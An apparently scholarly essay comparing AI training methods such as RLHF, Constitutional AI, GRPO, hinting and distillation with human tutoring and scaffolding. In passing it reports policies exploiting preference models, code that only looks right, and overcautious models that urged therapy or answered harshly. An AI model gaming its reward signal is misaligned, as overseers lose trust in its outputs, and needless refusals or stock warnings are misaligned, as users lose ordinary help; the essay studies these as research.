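The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 43 percentage points on a mathematics test, so a model can get much better at mathematics without using the word "wait". In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait". Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 41% to 78% and eliminated the word.

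Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the use of a word, not reflection itself, since a model can check its work without saying so. But the word matters for the comparison with private speech. An answer key contains no phrases that a model could repeat to itself. Rewards can make a way of talking more common or remove it, but the model almost always learned it from its training text.

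### Why Qwen learned to check and Llama didn't

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low level and had the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%.

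Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues suspected this explained the difference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows in some successful attempts. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of puzzle solutions that included checking and backtracking, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen.

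Llama did just as well when every sample solution was wrong, as long as the solutions still showed checking and backtracking. Filler text of the same length didn't help, which is evidence against the idea that the model just needed more room to compute. Llama seems to have learned to check and backtrack from the examples, and then learned from the rewards when doing so helped.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. This looks a little like private speech becoming silent, but the reward depended on the result, not the remarks, so Qwen may have dropped them because they no longer helped it earn the reward.

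It is unclear whether Llama did this without human feedback, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been through human feedback training, wrote the sample solutions. Llama might therefore have received human feedback second-hand. *SkillFactory*, a method presented at a conference in 2026, does without a stronger teacher by rearranging a model's own attempts into examples of checking and retrying. This makes it less likely that such examples must come from a model like Claude.

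Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's pretraining data. They collected one set of web pages about mathematics that contained checking and backtracking, and a second set that contained almost none. Another model rewrote both sets in the same format, and each came to 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after the second. This kind of comparison can identify a formative source, which here was text.

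### Judging conduct is a harder case

In Countdown, a short program can check whether the numbers make 32. Arithmetic can't settle whether an answer follows a principle such as "be considerate to someone who is grieving", because what counts as considerate depends on people. A model that judges its answers by this principle therefore needs some access to what people think.

DeepSeek faced this difference when it extended R1-Zero's method to build a general assistant, DeepSeek-R1. It kept the automatic rewards for mathematics and code. For helpfulness, it trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, and for safety it used answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit the preference models. DeepSeek also had people create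 training examples for tasks that had no reliable signal.

A model needs human standards to criticise itself, but it can get them without human feedback, from a written principle or from its pretraining text. Bai and colleagues' base models probably learned from their pretraining text to pick the less harmful of two answers.

In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) had models find their own principles for tasks such as open-ended writing. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters drafts an answer, looks at a reference answer, and proposes a principle that would bring the draft closer to the reference. It then revises the draft using the principle alone. If the revision is closer to the reference, the model trains on the draft, the principle and the revision. After several rounds, the models' win rate on a standard test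 of assistants rose by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The reference answer works like the finished truck in Wertsch's puzzle. The learner can look at it to see what is wrong with its own attempt, and later has to manage without it. With reference answers, nobody has to write the principles, but someone or something still has to supply the good answers.

Researchers have also tried Constitutional AI on small open models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports that the method made Llama 3-8B about 40% better on a measure of harmlessness and 9% worse on helpfulness. The model's revisions were often too poor to learn from, and training on them degraded its output, a problem known as model collapse. The paper recommends having a more capable model check the revisions before training.

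Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other developers had edited these models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The Llama-based models became clearly less harmful after criticising their answers, while Gemma and Qwen improved less.

Neither study settles whether feedback is necessary. Chacón Menke's models had probably been through safety training, because a model has to learn to refuse before anyone can remove its refusals. The collapse in Llama 3-8B seems to reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of feedback. Tan and colleagues also saw the benefit of their method grow with model size, from 0.09 points at 560 million parameters to 0.29 at 7 billion. Sufficient writing ability may be closer to a necessary condition than earlier feedback from human raters.

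### People in the pretraining text

If R1-Zero had an external regulator, it may have been the people who correct one another in its pretraining text. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment supports this, because Llama became better at learning to check its work after they added pages with more checking to its training text.

The people who wrote the training text never saw the model's work. A base model is like a girl who hears her older brother being told to check his sums. She may pick up the words and use them on herself, but nobody has adjusted the help to her. The text could therefore shape the model's self-criticism without being an external regulator.

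No study described here removed text in which people criticise each other from a model's pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on pages with little checking, but only after its ordinary pretraining, which had already included plenty of human argument. So even if a model can criticise itself without human feedback training, nobody knows whether it could do so without having read such text.

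The training data of recent base models also includes text written by AI assistants. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. Those models had been trained on human ratings and corrections, so R1-Zero may have inherited some human feedback indirectly through its base model.

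The problem may be worse for Qwen. Its developers included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models a bare question, the models always answered it instead of continuing it like ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested, so it behaved more like a pure text predictor.

LLaMA-65b is a cleaner case because its training text can't have contained many ChatGPT answers. Meta released it in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. But Self-Align didn't prompt it to criticise a draft. The best evidence of self-correction comes from newer base models, whose training text is also the most likely to include output from models trained on human feedback.

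### What would settle the question

A model probably does not need human feedback training to criticise itself on work that a program can mark. R1-Zero learned to do so without it. R1-Zero did have indirect exposure to models trained on human ratings, but this was probably not essential, since 0.6% of an ordinary pretrained model's answers were reflective and OLMo-2 showed early signs of reflection.

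It seems doubtful that a model needs earlier human feedback to criticise its own conduct against a written principle, but the question is still open. Base models have picked the less harmful of two answers, LLaMA wrote out how principles applied after seeing five examples, and R1-Zero checked and corrected its own work. None of these studies combined all three abilities in a single model trained without human feedback.

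A decisive experiment would start with a large base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with the output of earlier assistants filtered out. Developers would make three versions of it.

| Version | Further training | What it would mean if this version criticised its drafts well |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | None; researchers only describe the task in the prompt | Neither human feedback nor any other assistant training is necessary |
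| Rule-trained | Automatic rewards for instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in three sentences" | Human feedback is not necessary, though practice in following instructions might be |
| Human-trained | Demonstrations and helpfulness ratings, as in RLHF | Little by itself; this version shows how well the others could be expected to do |

Each version would write answers and then criticise them against the same principles. Before the criticism, researchers would secretly add a breach of a principle, such as a cruel remark or a dangerous instruction, to half the answers. Some principles should be unusual, so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating familiar complaints.

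Counting the flaws found would not be enough, because a critic that objects to everything would find them all. Kou and colleagues used a better measure in their test with planted arithmetic errors:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of flawed passages the model objects to, $F$ is the share of sound passages it objects to, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that objected equally often to both kinds of passage would have a $d'$ of zero. OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" after 47% of the flawed passages and 20% of the sound ones, so its $d'$ was 0.77. After reinforcement learning, the shares were 74% and 25%, and $d'$ rose to 1.29.

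People would then compare the drafts with the revisions without knowing which was which. Their judgements would never reach the models, so the comparison would not count as feedback.

If the prompted or rule-trained version could distinguish flawed drafts from sound ones and improve them, human feedback would not be necessary for principle-based self-critique. If only the version trained on human feedback succeeded, that would be real evidence that such feedback is necessary, but only for models of that size and with that training text. A larger model might not need human feedback, so researchers would have to repeat the test at several sizes.

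To find out whether a model needs to see human criticism in pretraining before it can criticise itself, researchers would have to pretrain a model from scratch on text without such criticism. Deciding what to remove would be difficult, because people criticise one another in novels, court judgments and recipe comments as well as in mathematics forums.

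## Does the feedback follow the model's competence?

Even if models can learn to criticise themselves without human feedback, the people who give feedback could still play the role for a model that an adult plays for a child. That depends partly on whether their help is contingent on the model's performance. Under the contingent shift rule, a tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. Human feedback training doesn't follow this rule, although parts of it do respond to what the model can currently do.

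### Three ways to follow a learner

Suppose a girl called Maya is learning to write essays. Her teacher can follow her progress in three ways.

- *Own answers.* The teacher marks the essay that Maya handed in this morning, instead of giving her a model essay or another pupil's marked work.
- *Changing standard.* In September the teacher praises a clear opening paragraph. By March she takes it for granted and comments on the argument.
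- *Help after failure.* When Maya can't write an ending, the teacher asks a question, then suggests a first sentence, then writes one. When Maya manages alone, the teacher stays quiet.

People use "adaptive" feedback to mean responding to a learner's own answers, raising the standard over time, or helping after failure. A teacher can do any one of these without the others. An examiner who marks every essay against the same scheme only responds to the pupils' own answers, and a strict teacher can raise her standard all year without offering a hint. Only help after failure is contingency in Wood's sense.

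### Four ways of using human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations has none of these features. A contractor writes each answer before the model has tried the request, so weak and strong models train on the same text, and that text doesn't change as a model improves. The updates do get smaller as the model learns to predict it.

Developers can also train a policy directly on a stored set of comparisons, without a separate preference model. The policy then learns which of two old answers the raters preferred, while its own new answers go unread. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) compared this with three rounds of training, with a retrained preference model in each. The version with fresh rounds won in head-to-head tests. (Another preference model stood in for the raters, so the experiment shows that fresh comparisons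 help, but not how well people would supply them.)

In standard RLHF, a preference model scores the policy's own current answers. Developers train this model on people's judgements of earlier answers and then freeze it, so an answer would get the same score on the first day of the policy's training as on the last, however much the policy had improved.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected new feedback about once a week for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's work on RLHF from before Constitutional AI. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and then trained a new preference model and a new policy. Because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, they showed the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

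Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed model, but it had also trained on about 20% more data, with better settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early answers, answers that an early preference model had picked as the best of several, and answers from refreshed models. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. The test can't separate the effect of the weekly refresh from the effect of picking better answers, but it shows that raters' judgements are more useful when the answers are closer to what the model can now do.

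Refreshed RLHF still differs from tutoring. Each round trains a new policy instead of continuing with the old one, so the feedback follows a series of models rather than a single learner. The raters also gave no extra help with difficult requests. They picked the better of two answers, even if both were poor.

| Training method | Feedback on the model's own current answers | Standard changes with skill | More help after failure |
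|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Preference training on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |
| RLHF with a frozen preference model | Yes, but from the preference model | No | No |
| Refreshed RLHF | Yes, with new human judgements about once a week | Partly, as raters compare better answers | No |

### What happens when every answer is wrong

Some training methods respond to a model's skill through arithmetic, whoever supplies the rewards. GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean for all the answers to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation. If the model writes eight answers, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, each answer's adjusted reward depends on how many of the eight are right.

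| Right answers out of 8 | Each right answer gets | Each wrong answer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(If all eight rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero.)

A right answer is reinforced less as the model gets better at the problem, and not at all once the model always solves it. A tutor similarly stops praising a child for something easy. But the training signal also disappears when all eight answers are wrong, which is when a tutor would help more. The model learns nothing from that attempt, and probably nothing from the next one either if the problem is far too hard.

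Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones, if each answer is right with probability $p$:

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight answers, a problem that the model solves half the time produces a useful group 99% of the time. A problem that it solves 1% or 99% of the time produces one only about 8% of the time.

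A preference model, by contrast, rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Eight good answers might all score between 2.00 and 2.01, but dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences as large as those between good and terrible answers. The training signal therefore continues after the model has mastered the task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a trained reward model. It also described a version that keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes, which is closer to refreshed RLHF.

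### Hints for problems the model can't solve

Several research groups give the model more help when all its answers fail, as a tutor would. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which takes its name from the psychology of scaffolding, adds a hint to the prompt if every answer to a problem is wrong. The early hints name the relevant concept, later ones outline a plan, and the last give steps of the calculation. The model gets them a little at a time until it succeeds, and its successful answer then replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight, this changes the feedback from zero for every answer to +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures go away with practice.

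One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests after this training, compared with 45.2% after ordinary GRPO. The average was 48.4% when the training went straight to the calculation steps and 47.7% when it showed each hint whole instead of in pieces. This fits Wood's finding that contingent teaching worked better than demonstrations alone. But some of the tests are small, and the paper's most prominent result, a rise from 30% to 43% on a 2024 competition, amounts to four more problems out of 30.

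Another model wrote the hints beforehand from the correct solutions, without seeing the student's mistakes. The student is shown only as much of the hints as it needs, but their content isn't tailored to its errors. The method also requires answers that a program can check, so it is hard to apply to tasks like creative writing.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the model the first part of a reference solution only after the model has failed every attempt at the problem, and waits until the next pass through the data to do so. The method keeps a guided answer only if it beats every unguided one, since part of a solution doesn't always help. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model in training generates the hints, and the method adds them only when a group of attempts no longer gives a training signal.

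AutoScaffold comes closest to a tutor who finds out why a learner is stuck. Every ten training steps, a teacher model, GPT-5.5, reads the student model's recent attempts and revises its advice. In one run, a small student model learning household tasks in a text-based simulation had trouble with tasks involving two objects. It kept picking up the first object again after putting it down, or never looked for the second. The teacher added a strategy for finding and placing the second object. It also made advice appear less often on cleaning tasks, which the student usually completed. The system tests new advice on spare tasks against the old advice and no advice before using it.

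After training with a teacher, the student succeeded on 93.9% of tasks without any advice, compared with 86.7% after the same kind of training without a teacher. A fixed set of advice from an earlier project resulted in only 78.6%, so poorly matched advice was worse than no advice. However, the fixed advice also differed in content, because its developers hadn't written it for this student.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of adjustment, using copies of the student saved at several points between steps 20 and 80. They trained each copy for another 20 steps in three separate runs, with the teacher's revised advice, its previous advice or no advice. The revised advice worked best every time. Since the three runs started with the same skill, this is good evidence that keeping the advice up to date helps. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, at 1.4 and 2.0 points for the two students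 tested.

Developers can also adjust the problems instead of the help. The formula for mixed groups favours problems that the model solves about half the time, whereas Wood recommended tasks on which a child mostly succeeds. Scaf-GRPO sorted problems by how well each model did on them before training, then dropped the easy ones and kept half of those the model could sometimes solve and all the hard ones. With this harder set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose by a relative 6% when it trained with hints, but by only 0.5% with ordinary GRPO. The harder set therefore helped mainly when combined with hints. The problems were sorted only once, so the selection didn't change as the model improved.

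In all of these methods, the helper is a program or another model. These methods show that developers can adjust training to the model's competence, but the human raters in RLHF do nothing similar.

### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation gives a model more detailed feedback on its own answers. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model grades every token in it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formula for the feedback on a single token, which amounts to

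$$A = \log \frac{p_T}{p_S}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities the teacher and the student assign to the token the student wrote, given the same request and partial answer. If the student assigned "therefore" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigned it 0.05, the feedback is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. If both assigned it 0.5, the feedback is zero.

This feedback shrinks as the student's predictions approach the teacher's. Unlike GRPO's, it remains even when every sampled answer is wrong, because the teacher can give some tokens in a wrong answer a higher probability than the student did and others a lower one. In one mathematics experiment, *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that tokens the student had given a low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the updates. Large gaps between teacher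 and student were also more common among those tokens.

A bigger correction doesn't necessarily give the student more help. The teacher doesn't move from a hint to a demonstration when the student fails, and its probabilities stay the same however skilled the student is. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the student's answers determine what text the teacher grades, so developers need to check whether the grades are reliable on that text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the grades become less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. For example, halfway through a confused proof, the teacher has to judge the next word of an argument it might never have started.

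Developers can also give the teacher information that the student lacks. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists reference solutions, written comments and the results of running code as examples. With such information, a copy of the student can serve as the teacher. Zeng and colleagues' expert likewise relied more on the correct solution than on superior ability.

### People adjust their feedback when they can watch the learner

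MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a long way round, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward).

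The researchers had programmed the dogs in advance. For two rounds, each dog behaved as its trainer expected, and in the third round every dog took the long safe route. All the trainers therefore saw the same first step in that round, but their ratings of it differed.

| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step in the third |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
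| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step if it improved on what the dog had done before and punish it if it didn't. Individual ratings varied widely, and the difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of what the learner usually does there. Suppose the route across the green squares is worth 1, the long route 2 and the short safe route 3. Under $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, taking the long route earns 2 − 1 = +1 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, 2 − 3 = −1 for a dog that usually takes the short route, and 0 for a dog that already takes the long route. Real trainers punished that last dog for carrying on as before. Like the formula, GRPO subtracts a baseline,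 which is the group's mean reward.

A learning method that treats this kind of feedback as a fixed reward can make a robot forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used an older method, TAMER, to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one reward. This was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot moved forward. With their own method, COACH, any reward for staying strengthens the behaviour.

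COACH trained a robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep reinforcement learning. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) distinguishes this policy-dependent feedback, which changes with what the learner usually does, from feedback that does not.

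RLHF loses much of this adjustment. A rater compares two answers without following the model's progress, and developers pool her choices with other raters' choices about other versions of the model. Suppose a plain but correct answer beats a wrong one in January and loses to a clear, well-organised one in June. A trainer who had followed the model would praise the plain answer in January and expect more in June. The preference model ranks the plain answer between the other two and gives it the same score in both months. Subtracting the model's average score can show that the answer is now below its usual standard, but can't recover the trainer's view of what the model should work on next.

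### When the policy leaves the range its raters judged

A preference model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared to train it. Training for higher scores moves the policy towards answers that are rare or absent in those comparisons, where the scores are less reliable. In over-optimisation, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy on one model's scores and checked its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust. The check would miss any mistakes both models shared, such as a bias toward long answers that was present throughout the data.

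Bai and colleagues' method of collecting harmlessness ratings also left a gap in the data. To explore how the models misbehaved, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers. The resulting data covered what a model should avoid, but offered little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request. Some early policies scored near the top of the range for harmlessness but were tiresome to use, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

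Over-trained Constitutional AI models had a similar problem. Some responded too harshly to harmful requests, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative questions. Their preference model had learned about harm from an AI's comparisons, but it was also frozen. A kind sentence probably improved some early answers. Someone who had read it in fifty replies would have stopped rewarding it, but the preference model scored each reply separately.

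The researchers also rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the models seemed to behave better. In this they acted more like tutors than the raters had, because the researchers saw what the models were getting wrong and changed the guidance to address it.

### Does the gap matter?

Much human teaching isn't contingent either. Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2011), in *Patterns of contingent teaching in teacher-student interaction*, observed three teachers at innovative schools and found that they seldom adapted their help or checked what pupils understood. In 2015, the same group published an experiment with 30 teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15, in which the pupils worked in small groups on a five-lesson project. Seventeen of the teachers took a course in contingent teaching, and the share of their help that was contingent rose from about 50% to about 80%.

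Contingent help had no significant overall effect on what pupils learned. But when the researchers controlled for pupils' effort, contingent help worked better on a multiple-choice test if groups worked alone for long periods, and less contingent help worked better if the teacher came often. This pattern did not appear in a second test, in which pupils had to explain which of three concepts was the odd one out. The result is fragile, especially because the teacher's help could itself have changed pupils' effort.

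If it did apply to models, contingency might matter little in RLHF, where every practice answer gets a score. However, the teachers in the experiment gave explanations and asked questions. A score contains neither, so frequent scores may not be much like frequent visits from a teacher.

Experiments on models are more relevant, but they don't all test contingency in Wood's sense. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) use "contingency" to mean prompt, direct and meaningful exchanges in conversation. Their student model was a BabyLM, a small language model trained on only as much text as a child might plausibly encounter, here 100 million words. The student continued a telephone conversation, a larger model rewrote its reply, and the student was trained to prefer the rewritten version. The best student trained this way scored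 0.50 on a combined measure of how well its text held together, compared with 0.43 for a baseline model.

In a second experiment, another teacher model raised the difficulty of its language step by step, from elementary to near-native. This brought little further benefit, and the students did about as well on general language tests when the teacher went from hard to easy. But the difficulty followed a preset schedule rather than the student's performance, so the experiment didn't test whether adjusting to the student helps. Human judges found even the best student's conversations grammatical and cohesive, but not coherent or appropriate.

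Patania and colleagues also found that their pupil model did about as well after a plain lecture as after an explanation that let it ask questions. This may be because the model can take in a whole lecture at once, so it gains little from a tutor who adjusts the lesson.

The evidence suggests that contingency matters most when a model keeps failing. Ordinary rewards work well on problems the model sometimes solves, but it learns nothing through GRPO from problems it never solves, and hints can change that. For conversation, the refreshed RLHF experiment suggests that raters should judge recent answers, although they don't have to give more help after poor ones. Wood accepted that most children learn without highly contingent tutors, so raters could still shape a model's standards without following its competence, though they aren't scaffolding it in his sense.

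### When the learner outgrows its raters

In Vygotsky's account, the helper knows more than the child, but a model can outgrow its raters. In the same way, a father who can explain fractions may be no help by the time his daughter reaches calculus, and she will need another teacher.

Bai and colleagues saw what may be an early sign of this. Their final preference model predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately when the answers were better. It matched their choices on 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% between answers picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from refreshed models. Two equally good answers are hard for anyone to choose between, so the drop doesn't show that the raters lacked the ability to judge the better answers.

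The crowdworkers also preferred the refreshed model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this, but it illustrates how a model can reach the level of the people who might write its demonstrations while other people can still judge its work, much as a piano teacher can hear wrong notes in a piece she can't play.

Human feedback fails when raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. CriticGPT found more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced reviewers did, so reviewers working alone would have given good marks to some faulty programs. A model trained on such marks can learn to write code that only looks right. Collecting new ratings every week wouldn't solve this, because they would contain the same kind of mistake.

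Contingent help would also break down, because a tutor has to notice a failure before she can respond to it. AutoScaffold's teacher was far more capable than its students, but developers training the most capable model have no stronger model to act as its teacher. They have to find failures by other means, such as answer keys, critics that help human raters, or teachers that have seen the solution.

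## Is the support gradually withdrawn?

A good tutor gives less help as her pupil improves. Human feedback training has no rule for doing this, or for giving extra help after a failure. Support for a model can still shrink in several ways, but only some of them resemble what a tutor does.

- *The lessons end.* The course finishes in August and the instructor goes home. Developers do the same when they stop training a model and release it, because all the feedback stops at once.
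- *An assistant takes over.* The instructor watches fewer of Leo's lengths herself and leaves the rest to a trainee. Developers do this when they let a model label most of the training data, so that the share of human labels falls.
- *The armbands lose air.* The instructor lets some out every week, or whenever Leo swims a width without trouble. Developers do this when they put hints in a model's prompts and later remove them.
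- *Leo judges his own stroke.* He notices that his legs are sinking and kicks harder before anyone shouts. A model does something similar if it takes over the job of the judge that scored its answers.

Letting air out of the armbands is an example of fading, and Leo taking over his own kick is an example of transfer of responsibility. The end of the course is neither, because it comes in August whether or not he can swim. The trainee's arrival is also neither, because the trainee may correct Leo as often as the instructor did.

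In standard RLHF, the support ends abruptly. The preference model scores the policy's last answer in training the same way it scored the first, and then the policy starts answering users without any scores. Developers may test the policy before they release it, but they don't gradually reduce the feedback as it improves.

### The KL penalty is a limit on change

The KL penalty in RLHF looks a little like support because it keeps the policy close to the supervised fine-tuned model. If developers weaken the penalty, they might seem to be withdrawing that support.

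But the penalty works in the opposite way to a scaffold, which gives the most support at the start, as a tutor does with a beginner. The penalty is zero at the first step, when the policy and the earlier model are identical, and rises as the policy changes.

The penalty also contains no guidance about the task. A policy that has improved by moving away from the earlier model receives the same penalty as one that has moved equally far and become worse. Because the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, removing it wouldn't show that the policy can perform the task without support.

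Some developers do remove the support. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* drops the penalty, following other recent work on reasoning, to let the model explore more freely. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar term that compares the model with its previous version, so the limit moves as the model changes.

The earlier model learned from human demonstrations, so a weaker penalty reduces human influence on the policy, but it doesn't reduce help with something the model can't yet do.

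### Human labels for the hard cases only

People are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to use them only where a machine is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having GPT-4o label every pair of answers in a dataset. They train a preference model on those labels and then check where it disagrees with them:

$$\Delta = r(\text{labelled winner}) - r(\text{labelled loser})$$

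Suppose GPT-4o preferred answer A to answer B. If the preference model scores A at 3 and B at 0.5, $\Delta$ is 2.5, and the label is probably right. If it scores A at 1 and B at 1.2, $\Delta$ is −0.2, and a person should check the label. If $\Delta$ is strongly negative, the label is so likely to be wrong that a program reverses it automatically. The researchers then train a new preference model on the human labels and the most trustworthy machine labels, and repeat the process.

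Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers raised agreement with the original raters from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds on Anthropic's data without human labels, agreement stayed at about 75%. A policy trained on the targeted labels beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on human labels throughout. This may be because the procedure filters out noisy labels.

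This is a large saving, but the support isn't gradually withdrawn. In the five-round test, people labelled the same number of pairs in each round, although the gains shrank. The process can stop early if the preference model has learned what people want, a little like a tutor leaving when her pupil no longer needs her. But the pupil here is the preference model, not the policy, which began training after people had finished labelling in the researchers' own tests.

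Most of the judging that people gave up went to GPT-4o and the preference model. Constitutional AI had split the work similarly, with people supplying about 43% of the comparisons and a model supplying the rest. In both cases another model took over work from the raters, and the policy still did not judge its own answers.

### Hints that disappear from the prompt

Model training does use fading in the tutor's sense, but mostly for hints. The simplest schedules reduce the hints after a fixed number of training steps. QuestA, which Zhang and colleagues compare with AutoScaffold, shows the model half of each solution for the first 100 steps and a quarter after that.

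*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) splits the hints for each problem into pieces and removes them one at a time, starting with the least valuable. It removes a piece each time the model has made a fixed number of attempts at that problem, whether or not they succeed. If the number were 20, a problem with three pieces would lose the last one after 60 attempts, and the model would then practise it without hints.

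Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, phase out hints for open-ended tasks such as medical advice and writing. Each request comes with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and the model sees part of the list while it writes. The share it sees follows a curve:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha (t - t_0)}}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, $t_0$ is the halfway point of the withdrawal, and $\alpha$ sets how sudden it is. With $\alpha = 10$ and $t_0 = 0.5$, the share is 95% at $t = 0.2$, 50% at $t = 0.5$ and 5% at $t = 0.8$. Within each group of answers, the first gets this full share, the others fall in between, and the last gets nothing, so the model always gets some practice without the list.

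Other methods remove help when the model succeeds. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, a problem gains one segment of the reference solution if every attempt at it fails, and loses one if any attempt succeeds. This is very close to Wood's contingent shift rule. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the expected change in the number of segments is

$$2(1-p)^K - 1$$

With four attempts, this becomes negative once $p$ passes about 16%, so help starts to fall well before the model can solve the problem reliably. Wood's tutor would also reduce her help after a single success, but she could restore it a moment later. The model has to wait until its next pass through the data to get more help. The main experiments had only three passes, so a problem could gain and lose help at most once.

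*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* likewise ties the strength of its hints to the policy's recent success rate. AutoScaffold leaves the decision to its teacher model, but instructs it to start withdrawing advice once the student succeeds more than half the time without it. In the household simulation, the teacher gave advice increasingly often for the first 50 steps, had almost stopped by step 80, and then resumed some advice for the two-object tasks that were still hard for the student. In mathematics, the teacher revealed an average of 28.7% of a solution at the start, which rose to 33.7% and then fell to 26.7%. The final share is only slightly lower than the first, although the researchers test the student without any hints.

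In these methods, the learner takes over responsibility for finding an answer but not for judging it. An answer key or a grader is used to mark every attempt until training ends, and in Zhou and colleagues' method the grader still has the whole checklist after the model can no longer see it.

### Does fading itself help?

According to *Tools for Scaffolding Students in a Complex Learning Environment* (2005), designers of educational software also misapply the term "scaffolding" to tools that neglect diagnosis, calibrated support and fading. Leaving out fading matters only if fading affects learning, and the evidence on whether it does has changed.

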